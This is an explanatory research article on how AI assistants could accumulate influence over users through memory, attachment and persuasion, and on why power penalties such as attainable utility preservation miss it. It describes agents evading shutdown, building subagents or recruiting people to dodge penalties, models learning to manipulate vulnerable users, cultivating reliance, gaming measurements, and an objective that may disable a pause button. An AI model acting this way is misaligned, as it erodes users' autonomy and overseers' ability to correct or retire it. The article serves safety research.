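# Limiting an AI assistant's memory, attachment and persuasion so that it cannot accumulate influence over people

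## Power penalties and the influence they fail to count

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that talks with people, gives them advice and carries out tasks. People who use one for months may come to trust, depend on or grow fond of it, and this gives it influence over what they do. If enough of them feel strongly, their feelings may also affect what happens when the developer wants to change the assistant or switch it off.

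AI safety research has paid more attention to power that a system holds directly, such as money, computing resources or access to other machines, than to its influence over people. One proposal is a power penalty, a term that designers subtract from a system's objective in proportion to the power the system itself gains. Such a penalty can miss power that other people hold. Developers can also, more crudely, restrict the assistant so that it gains influence over people slowly or not at all. They can limit what it remembers and how it persuades, discourage exclusive attachment to it, and reset or replace the model from time to time.

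### Power as a means

A system can have reason to acquire power even when power isn't part of its goal. Money, access and continued operation help with almost any task, so a planner that searches widely for good plans will tend to find plans that involve getting them. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the idea a mathematical form. It defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, measured by the best result the agent could reach from its present position, averaged over many randomly drawn goals. Suppose every place the agent might settle has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one place can expect 1/2. An agent that can choose between two places can expect 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws, and one that can choose among three can expect 3/4. Being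 switched off resembles being stuck in one place. The paper proves that in environments with certain symmetries, including many where someone can shut the agent down, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions.

These theorems concern optimal behaviour in idealised environments. A trained neural network need not be optimal for any reward function, and the paper does not predict when real systems might seek power on a large scale. Turner's (2022) doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extended the result to a wide range of suboptimal decision procedures.

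In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) list "power aversion" among the field's open problems. They suggest that one model could estimate how much power a task requires before another model starts on it, and that designers could penalise systems directly for seeking power. They also point out that some people will want systems that acquire power, because such systems are more useful. Whoever applies a penalty therefore gives up some of that usefulness.

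### How a power penalty works

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, is a well-studied example. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, designed it to prevent harmful side effects in general, and it restrains gains in power as part of that. The agent earns its task reward minus a charge for changing its own ability to achieve a set of other goals, which the designer supplies and may even pick at random:

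score(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × [ Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅) ]

Here s is the agent's situation, a is the action being considered, ∅ is doing nothing, and R is the task reward. Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i after a given action, with later rewards discounted. The numerator adds up how far action a moves these values from what they would be if the agent did nothing, and the denominator scales that sum to the agent's circumstances. λ is the weight given to the penalty.

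In an invented case with two auxiliary goals, an agent has to process a backlog of invoices. It can use the access it already has, or it can first acquire administrator rights over the whole network, which would speed up the job. The weight of 0.67 is the default in the *Conservative Agency* experiments.

| Action | Task reward | Attainable value of the two other goals | Total change from doing nothing | Score at λ = 0.67 |
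|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 and 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Use existing access | 1.0 | 10 and 9 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Acquire administrator rights first | 1.2 | 18 and 16 | 14 | 0.73 |

With the penalty, the agent uses its existing access instead of taking the administrator rights. If the designer sets λ below about 0.31, the agent prefers the administrator rights again. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of these methods, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe the obvious way to choose the weight, which is to start so high that the agent does nothing and then lower it until the agent does something useful. They caution that this assumes a safe and effective range exists between the two extremes, and that people could tell when they had left it.

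The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses so that it also applies when the agent evades shutdown. Suppose the agent predicts that it will be switched off if it does nothing. Evading shutdown would leave it better able to pursue the auxiliary goals than inaction would, and a penalty on losses alone would not count that gain.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds containing hazards such as a crate that the agent could get permanently stuck in a corner. The agent avoided this side effect with as few as five randomly generated auxiliary goals. Turner later reported that the approach scaled to more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, though he acknowledges in his thesis that it offers no method that reliably prevents power-seeking. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still uses the idea, but replaces the Q-values with arbitrary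 scoring functions and adjusts λ during operation to guarantee a bound on the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

The simplest version of AUP failed one of the original tests in a way that matters for influence over people. In that test, the agent could disable its off-switch either immediately or one step later. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now has a value of 250, and waiting one step first has a value of 249. The penalty before scaling is therefore 1, although staying on is worth about 250 more than shutting down. Because the agent could disable the switch a moment later, the comparison treats most of the gain as something the agent already had. Turner and colleagues propose comparing longer sequences, in which the agent acts once and then does nothing for several steps. This makes the penalty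 substantial again.

### The subagent loophole

Every Q in the formula refers to what this particular agent could achieve. Researchers call such a measure indexical. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Stuart Armstrong, 2020) showed how an agent could exploit this indexicality.

In Armstrong's example, a robot on a grid earns its task reward by reaching a blue button. The penalty tracks a single auxiliary goal, reaching a red button eight moves away. The robot builds a second robot from nearby parts and programs it to do nothing for two turns, then pursue the first robot's goals. At every stage of the building, the first robot could still get to the red button as quickly as before, and the two idle turns ensure that the second robot cannot get in its way. The first robot's ability to reach the red button has not changed, so the penalty is zero. From then on, the first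 robot does nothing, which never incurs a penalty under this comparison, while the second robot acts without restriction.

Changing the baseline does not stop the first robot from avoiding the penalty by building a helper. Suppose the penalty compares the present with a world in which the first robot had never acted, and penalizes any increase in the first robot's ability to reach the red button. The first robot must now stay at least eight squares from that button, so it has to take a winding corridor of 28 moves to the blue one. The helper can take the direct route in nine. It passes close to the red button, but the measured ability does not change because the first robot has not moved. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.39 after nine moves and 0.05 after 28. Building the helper therefore gives a higher return as long as it takes fewer than 19 turns.

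To escape the penalty, the agent has to give up some control over its helper. If the first robot could shout "go south!" and the second would obey, the first could get the red button pressed almost at once, and the penalty would count that ability. Armstrong also finds that subagents let an agent become stronger than an indexical penalty would allow, but do not let it escape a penalty on becoming weaker. He judges that subagents mostly neutralise AUP's attempt to limit power, and traces this to the more general problem that an agent can restrict its own future actions so that its measured ability stays low while its effect on the world grows.

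Measures that ignore who holds the ability avoid this problem. One proposal would describe the world through billions of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, and penalise changes in them whoever causes the changes. Naiff and Goel note that building a subagent makes no difference to such a measure. But someone must still choose the facts, and the measure would cover influence only if people's loyalties were among them. Widening AUP to count everyone's abilities could create another problem. A commenter under Armstrong's post blamed the loophole on the formula's failure to distinguish humans from subagents, and warned that one simple repair would give the agent an incentive to stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals.

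### When the helper is a person

Naiff and Goel treat the subagent as a symptom of a wider problem, since an agent could instead convince a human to act for it. Much of Armstrong's argument still applies when a human replaces the subagent. Once the assistant has won a user's loyalty, it can do nothing while the user acts. The user's actions are the user's own, and the assistant's inaction incurs no penalty under the step-by-step comparison. The assistant also doesn't have to build a person, and people already have things an assistant may lack, such as a bank account, a vote, or a job with administrator rights.

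Armstrong's robot avoids the penalty because its maker can specify exactly when it waits and when it acts. An assistant cannot program people this way. A person has other commitments and sources of advice, and can stop cooperating at any point. Someone who defends an assistant today may switch to a competitor next month, or may have been using the assistant's support for their own purposes all along. Even a great deal of influence over people is therefore harder to direct than a subagent, and less dependable.

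A user who reliably does what the assistant asks in effect extends the assistant's abilities, so a perfect calculation of Q would include everything that user could do on request. In principle, then, AUP already penalizes some influence over people. Suppose the invoice agent, while earning a task reward of 1.0, also wins the goodwill of a network administrator. If its value estimates predict that the administrator would grant later requests, the attainable values might rise from 10 and 10 to 14 and 14, and the score falls to 0.73. If the estimates leave out the administrator's likely cooperation, the values stay at 10 and 10, the penalty is zero and the score is 1.0. The formula is the same in both cases, so counting this influence depends on having a good model of how people will respond to requests that nobody has yet made, and such a model is hard to build or check.

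Timing weakens the penalty even where the model is good. An assistant that could win someone over in this conversation could usually do so in the next one, so a comparison with a single step of inaction will find little difference, just as it did with the off-switch. Once a person is loyal, they are loyal whether the assistant acts or not, so the step-by-step penalty never counts the loyalty it already holds. A baseline in which the assistant had never existed would keep penalizing that loyalty, but this kind of baseline creates a different problem, which Turner and colleagues illustrate with a robot whose job is to rescue vases from a conveyor belt. The robot may save a vase, collect the reward, and then destroy the vase to return the world to how it would have been.

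### Influence reserves

A power penalty tends to miss an AI system's *influence reserve*, which is the loyalty, trust or dependence in people that the system could later draw on to get something done, or to avoid being changed or switched off. The loyalty people already hold is the stock, and whatever each conversation adds to it is the flow. Forgetting and disappointment reduce the stock.

A hypothetical example shows why the distinction matters. An assistant's reserve of influence could be measured by the number of people who would take its side in a dispute with its developer. If 20 people join that group each month and 5% of its members leave, the group grows until losses match gains at 400 people. If the developer then halves the inflow, the group will eventually shrink to 200, but after thirteen months it will still number about 300. A restriction on the flow reduces an existing stock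 only slowly, so it works best if it is in place from the start.

An AI system can build up a reserve of influence without planning to. A program that gives useful answers, stays patient and remembers a user's circumstances will earn trust, much as a good family doctor does, and lonely people may become attached to it whatever its designers intended. The user protests when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model can be explained without supposing that the model organised them. A reserve can also serve someone other than the system. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, describes AI as a new form of soft power because whoever controls the systems people turn to for emotional support has significant influence over their wellbeing and decisions. Trust in a reliable adviser is often well placed, so a reserve is not harmful in itself. The concern is that it could be used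 later, in circumstances the person never agreed to.

### How many people could be involved

Enough people use AI assistants that modest effects on each person can add up. *AI as a secret confidant* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports a 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 49% of US respondents said they use chatbots. Among all adults, 10% use them for emotional support or advice and 4% for company. The share using them for emotional support or advice rises to 20% among adults under 30.

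Other surveys give much higher figures for social use, largely because their questions are broader. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. It then surveyed 1,000 people who had used them for social, emotional or personal purposes. According to *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*, 67% of this group had sought health and lifestyle advice, 41% had consulted their companion about finances, and 11% had used it to explore who or what to vote for. These answers come closer to measuring influence than a count of users does, because they concern decisions with effects outside the conversation, but they don't show whether people followed the advice they received.

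*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a November 2026 Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Eighty-two per cent had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. In most countries, the most common rating for the quality of that companionship was middling. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both. *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports on a survey of people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland, nearly half of whom had discussed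 intimate or personal matters with a chatbot.

CIP surveyed about 1,058 people across 70 countries and found that 42.8% turned to AI for emotional support or personal issues at least once a week, and that 38% trusted AI to make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives would. These figures measure use and stated trust, not how many people would make a sacrifice because an assistant asked, or would resist its withdrawal. They therefore indicate how many people an assistant could influence, but not how much influence it would have over them.

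### Four design limits

A design limit is a restriction built into the deployed product or its training that applies whether or not anyone has measured influence. Bounded memory restricts what an assistant may keep or use from earlier conversations with the same person. Attachment limits discourage exclusive bonds that displace other people or sources of advice, but allow ordinary liking and frequent use. Persuasion limits restrict how an assistant may try to change minds, on which subjects, or how large an effect it may have. Resetting clears the stored context of one running copy of a model, rotation replaces that copy with a different model or persona, and retirement withdraws a model from service.

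Limits on memory, attachment and persuasion mainly restrict the flow of new influence, not the stock already accumulated. Resetting an assistant and similar measures change only the machine's side of the relationship. Deleting an assistant's notes about a person does not remove that person's feelings about the assistant, so the stock of influence can remain.

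## Trying to measure influence stored in people

A developer would have to measure the influence reserve to include it in a power penalty, and could use the same measurement to check whether a design limit was working. The reserve is hard to measure because it consists of things people have not yet done.

### What the number would mean

Measuring a reserve means comparing two versions of one person. One has used the assistant for months. The other is the same person as they would be if the relationship had never formed. For a request a, the reserve held in person i is the difference between two probabilities:

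reserveᵢ(a) = Pᵢ(does a when asked, with the relationship) − Pᵢ(does a when asked, without it)

Adding this up over all users gives the total reserve for that request. The assistant makes the request in both terms because even an unfamiliar AI can be persuasive. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations averaging seven minutes could raise the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points.

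Suppose an assistant asks its 1,000 users to sign a petition against its retirement, and 30% do. If they had never used the assistant before, 22% would have signed when asked in the same way, and 10% would have signed without being asked. The request then accounts for 12 percentage points and the relationship for 8, so the reserve of influence is 80 signatures. Counting all 300 signatures would overstate it almost fourfold.

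The answer depends on the request. A person who would sign a petition may refuse to share a password, so whoever applies the penalty must choose which requests count, much as designers choose the auxiliary goals in AUP. People may also act without being asked, as users did when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. In that case, the announcement of the withdrawal replaces the request in both terms.

No one can observe both terms for the same person, but an experiment can estimate the average difference by randomly assigning some people to a long relationship and others to none, then making the same request of everyone.

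### Dispositions that stay hidden

Someone who would defend an assistant may use it in exactly the same way as someone who would not. Asking people how they feel is easier than waiting for a crisis, but feelings can be a poor guide to action. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the two using 14,779 UK adults and eight real petitions, counting a signature only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website. Across 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across eight persuasion strategies in a second study, it was 0.18. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

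With so few data points, a moderate correlation could have been missed. The comparison is also between conditions, not individuals, so a questionnaire might still identify the people most likely to act. But the conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the cause, and increased signing mainly among those who did. If loyalty to an assistant works the same way, its most enthusiastic users could be ready to act even though their questionnaire answers barely change.

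*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found a similar gap. When an AI used personal context, people made different decisions but rated the AI much the same. They did report feeling more influenced, so asking directly about influence revealed an effect that the ratings did not show.

A developer could measure users' willingness to do small favours by making a harmless request to a random sample of them and counting how many comply. Compliance with requests that could cause harm is more difficult to test. To learn whether administrators would give an assistant their passwords, an experimenter would have to ask for the passwords or stage a convincing imitation of the request. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, kept the possible harm in their experiments low for ethical reasons.

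### Earned and cultivated trust

People may trust an assistant because it has been right, or because it has practised cultivation, meaning output that makes people rely on it more in future but is less useful now. Standard trust scales do not distinguish between these causes. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used a scale on which people rate whether an AI is truthful, has integrity, and is dependable and capable. A competent adviser should score well on this scale, but a flatterer can too. Participants trusted and preferred the sycophantic AI even when its advice made them less inclined to repair a conflict.

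Inspecting the assistant's messages for manipulation does not solve the problem either. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They compared how often Google's Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques with how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed. More frequent manipulation did not consistently come with larger changes. A formal model of advice proves that reliance can also grow through messages that all look harmless.

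An estimate of stored influence doesn't need to separate honestly earned trust from other trust, because a system can use both. But a penalty based on that estimate would also penalize the assistant for giving good advice. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) suggests checking whether users understood the purpose of a recommendation, considered real alternatives, and could decline or revise it. These checks could distinguish a person who relies on good advice from one who has stopped judging it, though they don't show how the trust arose.

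### Small effects on many people

Suppose a relationship with an assistant raises the share of people who would do something on request from 10% to 10.1%. Among 100 million users, that is 100,000 more people. A trial would need about 1.4 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. To detect a difference of one percentage point, it would need about 14,000 in each group.

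Few academic researchers could run the larger trial, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could, for example by varying a feature that builds familiarity. Its existing records would be weaker evidence, because heavy users differ from light users in many ways. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* cites a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which the randomly assigned types of chatbot and conversation had no significant effects. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the extra use may not have caused them.

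Averages can also hide an effect concentrated in a few users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), researchers trained language models on feedback from simulated users. In some runs only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, and the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. An average effect of 0.1 points could similarly be an effect of five points on 2% of users and none on the rest. A developer would find such an effect more easily if they knew which users to examine.

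### When the measure becomes a target

When a penalty depends on a measurement, training rewards anything that lowers the measurement, including changes that leave the influence intact. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) measured perceptions such as trust and objectivity separately from how right people felt in a conflict and how willing they were to make amends. If a penalty used the trust ratings, an assistant could reduce the penalty, but not necessarily its influence, by attaching a warning to its flattery.

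The study of simulated user feedback shows how training can produce such a result. Using other language models to filter out manipulative responses during training helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation. Real people may react differently from simulated ones, but a penalty has the same problem as the filter, because training can favour whatever it misses.

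This obstacle is weaker if auditors keep the measurement out of training. Even then, a developer who repeatedly discards versions with bad scores will tend to keep any that score well for the wrong reasons. Varied tests that the developer does not see would reduce this risk.

### Patterns in real conversations

Despite these obstacles, records of ordinary use can show where influence may be accumulating. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not their own, or act against their values. It also rated four conditions that might increase this risk: treating the AI as an authority, attachment, dependence and vulnerability.

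Language models read the conversations, to protect users' privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated these from none to severe on each scale. To check the ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is a lenient test, because on a four-level scale a rating of mild is within one level of everything except severe. A separate check showed that Haiku had removed 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

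Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer, but each kind still appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Opus also found signs in 0.048% of conversations that people had actually adopted distorted beliefs, and in 0.018% that they had taken actions they regretted or that otherwise conflicted with their values. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

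The rates are less certain than they look. The 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those that Haiku kept. If Opus wrongly rated 1% of the kept conversations as severe, those errors could account for nearly all of the 1,140, and a check on 50 conversations is too small to rule that out. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their results as precise, but they think the figures for actual distortion are probably a lower bound, since people may not recognise the harm or may never return to mention it.

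Disempowerment potential generally rose with the severity of attachment and dependence. Most of the attachment was to the AI system itself, not to a character the user had invented, and some users kept documents to preserve its identity from one conversation to the next. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential were rated favourably more often than average. Developers therefore cannot rely on user ratings to reveal the problem, and training on them may make it worse.

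Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in isolation, so they could not follow one person's attachment over several months or see what most people did after a conversation ended. They also could not compare users with how they would have been without Claude, which is necessary to estimate stored influence. Other assistants may produce different patterns.

### Penalising changes in preferences

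*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes penalizing a recommender system for its estimated influence on people's preferences. These systems, which choose what appears in a feed, can increase engagement by showing people what they like or by changing their tastes to something easier to satisfy.

The method trains a neural network on records of which items a recommender showed and which ones users picked. The network learns to predict how users' preferences will change, using an assumed rule for how people choose. It then simulates how the same users' preferences would change under a recommender that hasn't been deployed. Carroll and colleagues compared the result with two baselines, the users' initial preferences and the preferences they would develop if a recommender picked items at random, which approximated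 having no recommender.

The penalised recommender was trained to choose items that users would like under their current preferences and under both baselines, with equal weight on each. The table compares it with a recommender trained only for engagement. Both recommenders learned by interacting directly with simulated users.

| Recommender | Engagement under current preferences | Under initial preferences | Under random-recommender preferences | Total |
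|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Trained with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and kept preferences much closer to both baselines. It also worked when the recommender trained against the learned model of users. That model estimated a total of 7.17 for the unpenalised recommender, whose true total was 3.36, and 15.15 for the penalised one, whose true total was 15.52. It still ranked the two correctly, but it greatly understated the problem with the unpenalised recommender, which was the one shifting preferences.

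Carroll and colleagues simulated all of these users, in a setting they chose because it gave a recommender reason to manipulate. The random baseline is also hard to apply to an assistant. A random feed still contains items that people might want, but an assistant writes its own replies, and receiving random text would not resemble life without the assistant. People with little or no exposure to the assistant would be a better comparison.

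*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a deeper problem with baselines. In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if a system turned him into a believer. The first exposure scores −100 by his preferences at the time, and each later one scores +100, so a system that plans more than two steps ahead scores higher by converting him. Judging every exposure by his initial preferences prevents this. But if Bob starts as a believer, a system following the same rule keeps showing him conspiracy theories and never helps him change.

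Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. All of them either allowed undesirable influence or were so cautious that doing nothing was often the best policy. They also note that the same mathematics could describe influence that most people would welcome. A measurement can therefore show that someone has changed, but people still have to decide whether the change was legitimate.

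### Measuring what people keep

Another approach is to measure the power that people have, not the power that the AI holds. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count the effective number of goals a person could achieve:

W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

V(g) is the probability that the person would achieve goal g, given their own limitations and how everyone else, including the AI, would behave. Someone who is certain to achieve whichever of four goals they choose has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, the sum would be 4 × 0.5² = 1, and the person would have log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The AI's objective combines these scores across people and gives most weight to those with the least power. In a small simulated world, a robot trained with this objective learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of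 a person's way, without knowing where the person wanted to go.

This objective does not directly restrict the AI's own power. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the system might gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. It might also manipulate people's beliefs about one another if this helped them achieve more goals.

Dependence can even raise the score. Suppose someone can reliably achieve eight goals with an assistant and two without it. Their power is 3 bits while the assistant works and 1 bit if it disappears. The 2-bit difference would be a useful measure of dependence, but an AI that maximises the first number has no direct reason to reduce the difference. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume a small chance that it will start to act randomly or against human power, which would give it a reason to keep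 people able to manage without it.

The same difference affects whether people can switch the system off. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) shows that, in a simplified case, the AI will usually leave a pause button enabled but may disable it if people would lose too much power during the pause. The AI will usually disable a button that would destroy it. People's dependence on this kind of AI therefore gives it a reason to resist shutdown, even before anyone defends it.

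Loyalty is harder to detect with the metric. It covers goals a person might have rather than their actual goals, so someone who has come to want whatever the assistant wants can keep a full score. Heitzig and Potham have also not yet studied how people influence one another's power, and they leave methods for estimating the metric in large, realistic settings to later work.

### What present instruments can detect

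Current methods are best at finding patterns across a population. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign against the withdrawal of GPT-4o. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, 13% practical dependence on it, and 6% both. The withdrawal made these ties visible, but people chose whether to post, so the percentages do not apply to GPT-4o's users as a whole.

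Questionnaires can detect attachment in individuals, and their results are somewhat related to behaviour. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), each extra point of perceived closeness to a chatbot was associated with €1.00 more in donations, though this does not show that closeness caused the generosity. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) put money at stake more directly. Participants decided how much of a 100-point endowment to send to an AI, which received three times that amount and chose how much to return. However, participants may have sent points because they expected to profit, rather than because they were willing to lose something for the AI's sake.

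To detect a usable reserve, researchers would need to combine two existing designs. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) compared people who talked with an AI repeatedly over a month with 1,506 others who did so only once. If the AI then asked both groups to sign a real petition, as in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the difference in signing rates would estimate the reserve added by the month. With 1,500 people in each group and 20% of the comparison group signing, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about four percentage points. Across 100 million users, that difference would mean about four million extra signatures.

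## A model of when an adviser invests in being relied on

An assistant that does better when people rely on it has a reason to make them rely on it more. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, works out when that reason is strong enough to change the assistant's behaviour, and which safeguards would weaken it. The model has one person and one AI that can only give advice. Researchers call this kind of confinement boxing, and have long worried that a persuasive adviser could still affect the world through whoever reads its answers, even though that person is free to ignore them. Oberman adds that the habit of following advice can grow over a relationship, and that the adviser's own messages can strengthen it.

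### The two equations

In each round the adviser sends a message and the person acts. What happens next is a mixture of two possibilities:

xₜ₊₁ ~ (1 − εₜ) × T₀(xₜ) + εₜ × D(xₜ, mₜ)

Here x is the person's situation, m is the message and t counts the rounds. T₀ gives the chances of each outcome if the person does what they would have done anyway, and D gives the chances if they do what the message recommends. The weight ε is reliance, the share of behaviour that follows the advice. If ε is 0.2, the person follows the advice in one round out of five on average. At 0 the adviser has no effect, and at 1 it in effect chooses the person's actions.

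Reliance then changes from round to round:

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ) × εₜ + η(mₜ) × (1 − εₜ)

Here η is how strongly a message cultivates reliance, and δ is the fraction of reliance that fades each round. The factor (1 − ε) is the room left for reliance to grow. If η is 0.01 and nothing fades, a cultivating message raises a new user's reliance from 0 to 1%, but adds only half a percentage point for someone already at 50%. An adviser that cultivates reliance in every round pushes it towards η ÷ (η + δ), which is 50% if the two rates are equal and 100% if reliance never fades.

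Oberman's everyday example is a person who asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the person stops checking them. A year later they follow every turn and could not work out the route alone. They still want to reach the same places, but they have lost the habit of overruling the advice.

The influence reserve depends on reliance. Suppose someone would do a certain thing unprompted with probability p, and their reliance on an unfamiliar assistant is ε₀. The reserve for that request is (ε − ε₀) × (1 − p). In the earlier petition example, where 10% would have signed unprompted, the relationship would have raised reliance from about 13% to 22%.

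### When cultivation pays

The adviser's reward in each round is the user's approval:

reward = q(m) + α × ε

The first term depends on the message. A plain, maximally helpful answer earns the most approval, and a cultivating message earns c less because it is slightly less useful. The second term grows with reliance, on the reasoning that a user who already defers to the adviser will second-guess an answer less and rate it more highly. Each unit of reliance adds α to approval. Oberman assumes this effect rather than deriving it.

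Cultivation is therefore an investment in which the adviser gives up c now for extra approval in later rounds. The adviser discounts later rewards by a factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward n rounds away is multiplied by γⁿ, so a γ close to 1 describes a patient adviser.

A cultivating message raises reliance in the next round by η(1 − ε). One round later (1 − δ) of that increase is left, then (1 − δ)², and so on. Multiplying by α and discounting gives the return:

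return = αη(1 − ε)γ × [1 + γ(1 − δ) + γ²(1 − δ)² + …] = αη(1 − ε)γ ÷ [1 − γ(1 − δ)]

Cultivating pays if this exceeds c. The return is largest when the person doesn't yet rely on the adviser at all, so setting ε to 0 and the return equal to c gives the least patience at which cultivation is ever worthwhile:

γ* = c ÷ [αη + c(1 − δ)]

Below this threshold, the best policy is to answer plainly in every round. Above it, cultivation pays at first but yields less as the room for growth shrinks. Solving the same equation for ε gives the level at which one more cultivating message would no longer cover its cost:

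ε̂ = 1 − c[1 − γ(1 − δ)] ÷ (αηγ)

If reliance does not fade, Oberman proves that the adviser's best policy is to cultivate reliance in every round until it reaches ε̂ and to answer plainly from then on. Cultivation comes first because reliance gained early has longer to earn approval. If reliance does fade, cultivation can benefit the adviser only below ε̂, and the best stopping point may be lower. In the four cases Oberman computed, the adviser stopped cultivating somewhat below ε̂, and in some of them it resumed whenever reliance had dropped.

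### Fifteen rounds and sixteen

In Oberman's smallest example, a person chooses in each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy task worth 0. Without the adviser, the person always picks the hard task. The adviser recommends the easy task in both of its working messages, so the person can be sure of only 1 − ε per round.

Let α = 1, c = 0.1 and η = 0.01, with no fading. The patience threshold is 0.1 ÷ 0.11, or about 0.909. An adviser with γ = 0.95 is above this threshold. It values a reward 14 rounds away about half as much as an immediate one. Its stopping level is 1 − (0.1 × 0.05) ÷ (0.01 × 0.95), or about 0.47. Starting from zero, it cultivates for 64 rounds.

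Now suppose that reliance returns to zero after a fixed number of rounds. A message sent in the first round has only the rest of the session in which to earn back its cost. Oberman shows that cultivation pays only if the session is longer than

τ* = 1 + ln ε̂ ÷ ln γ

which is about 15.6 rounds here. Applying the same equations to longer sessions shows how quickly reliance builds beyond the threshold.

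| Rounds before a reset | Return on cultivating in the first round (cost 0.1) | Cultivating messages in the best policy | Highest reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.097 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 | 0.102 | 1 | 1% |
| 50 | 0.175 | 27 | 24% |
| 100 | 0.189 | 54 | 42% |
| No reset | 0.190 | 64 | 47% |

The incentive appears suddenly when sessions reach 16 rounds, but at that length the adviser sends only one cultivating message and reliance reaches only 1%. Sessions have to be several times longer before the adviser gains much influence.

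The fifteen-round limit depends heavily on the inputs, so it is not a recommended length. If each cultivating message were ten times as effective (η = 0.1), the longest session without an incentive to cultivate would be two rounds. If cultivating lowered approval by half as much (c = 0.05), it would be six. If reliance instead faded by 5% a round, the patience threshold would rise to 0.952, and an adviser with γ = 0.95 would never cultivate, even without a reset. A developer would need to estimate all these quantities for a real product before using the formula to choose a session length.

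### Checks at launch and on each message

In the model, a developer who finds before release that people hardly rely on an adviser cannot use that finding to bound the eventual loss, because the adviser's messages can later change how much people rely on it. Suppose measured reliance at launch is zero, with the same α, c and η as before. An adviser with γ = 0.90 will leave it there. One with γ = 0.99 will raise it to about 90%, and one with γ = 0.999 to about 99%. Since the launch measurement is the same in all three cases, no formula based on it alone can rule out a nearly total loss.

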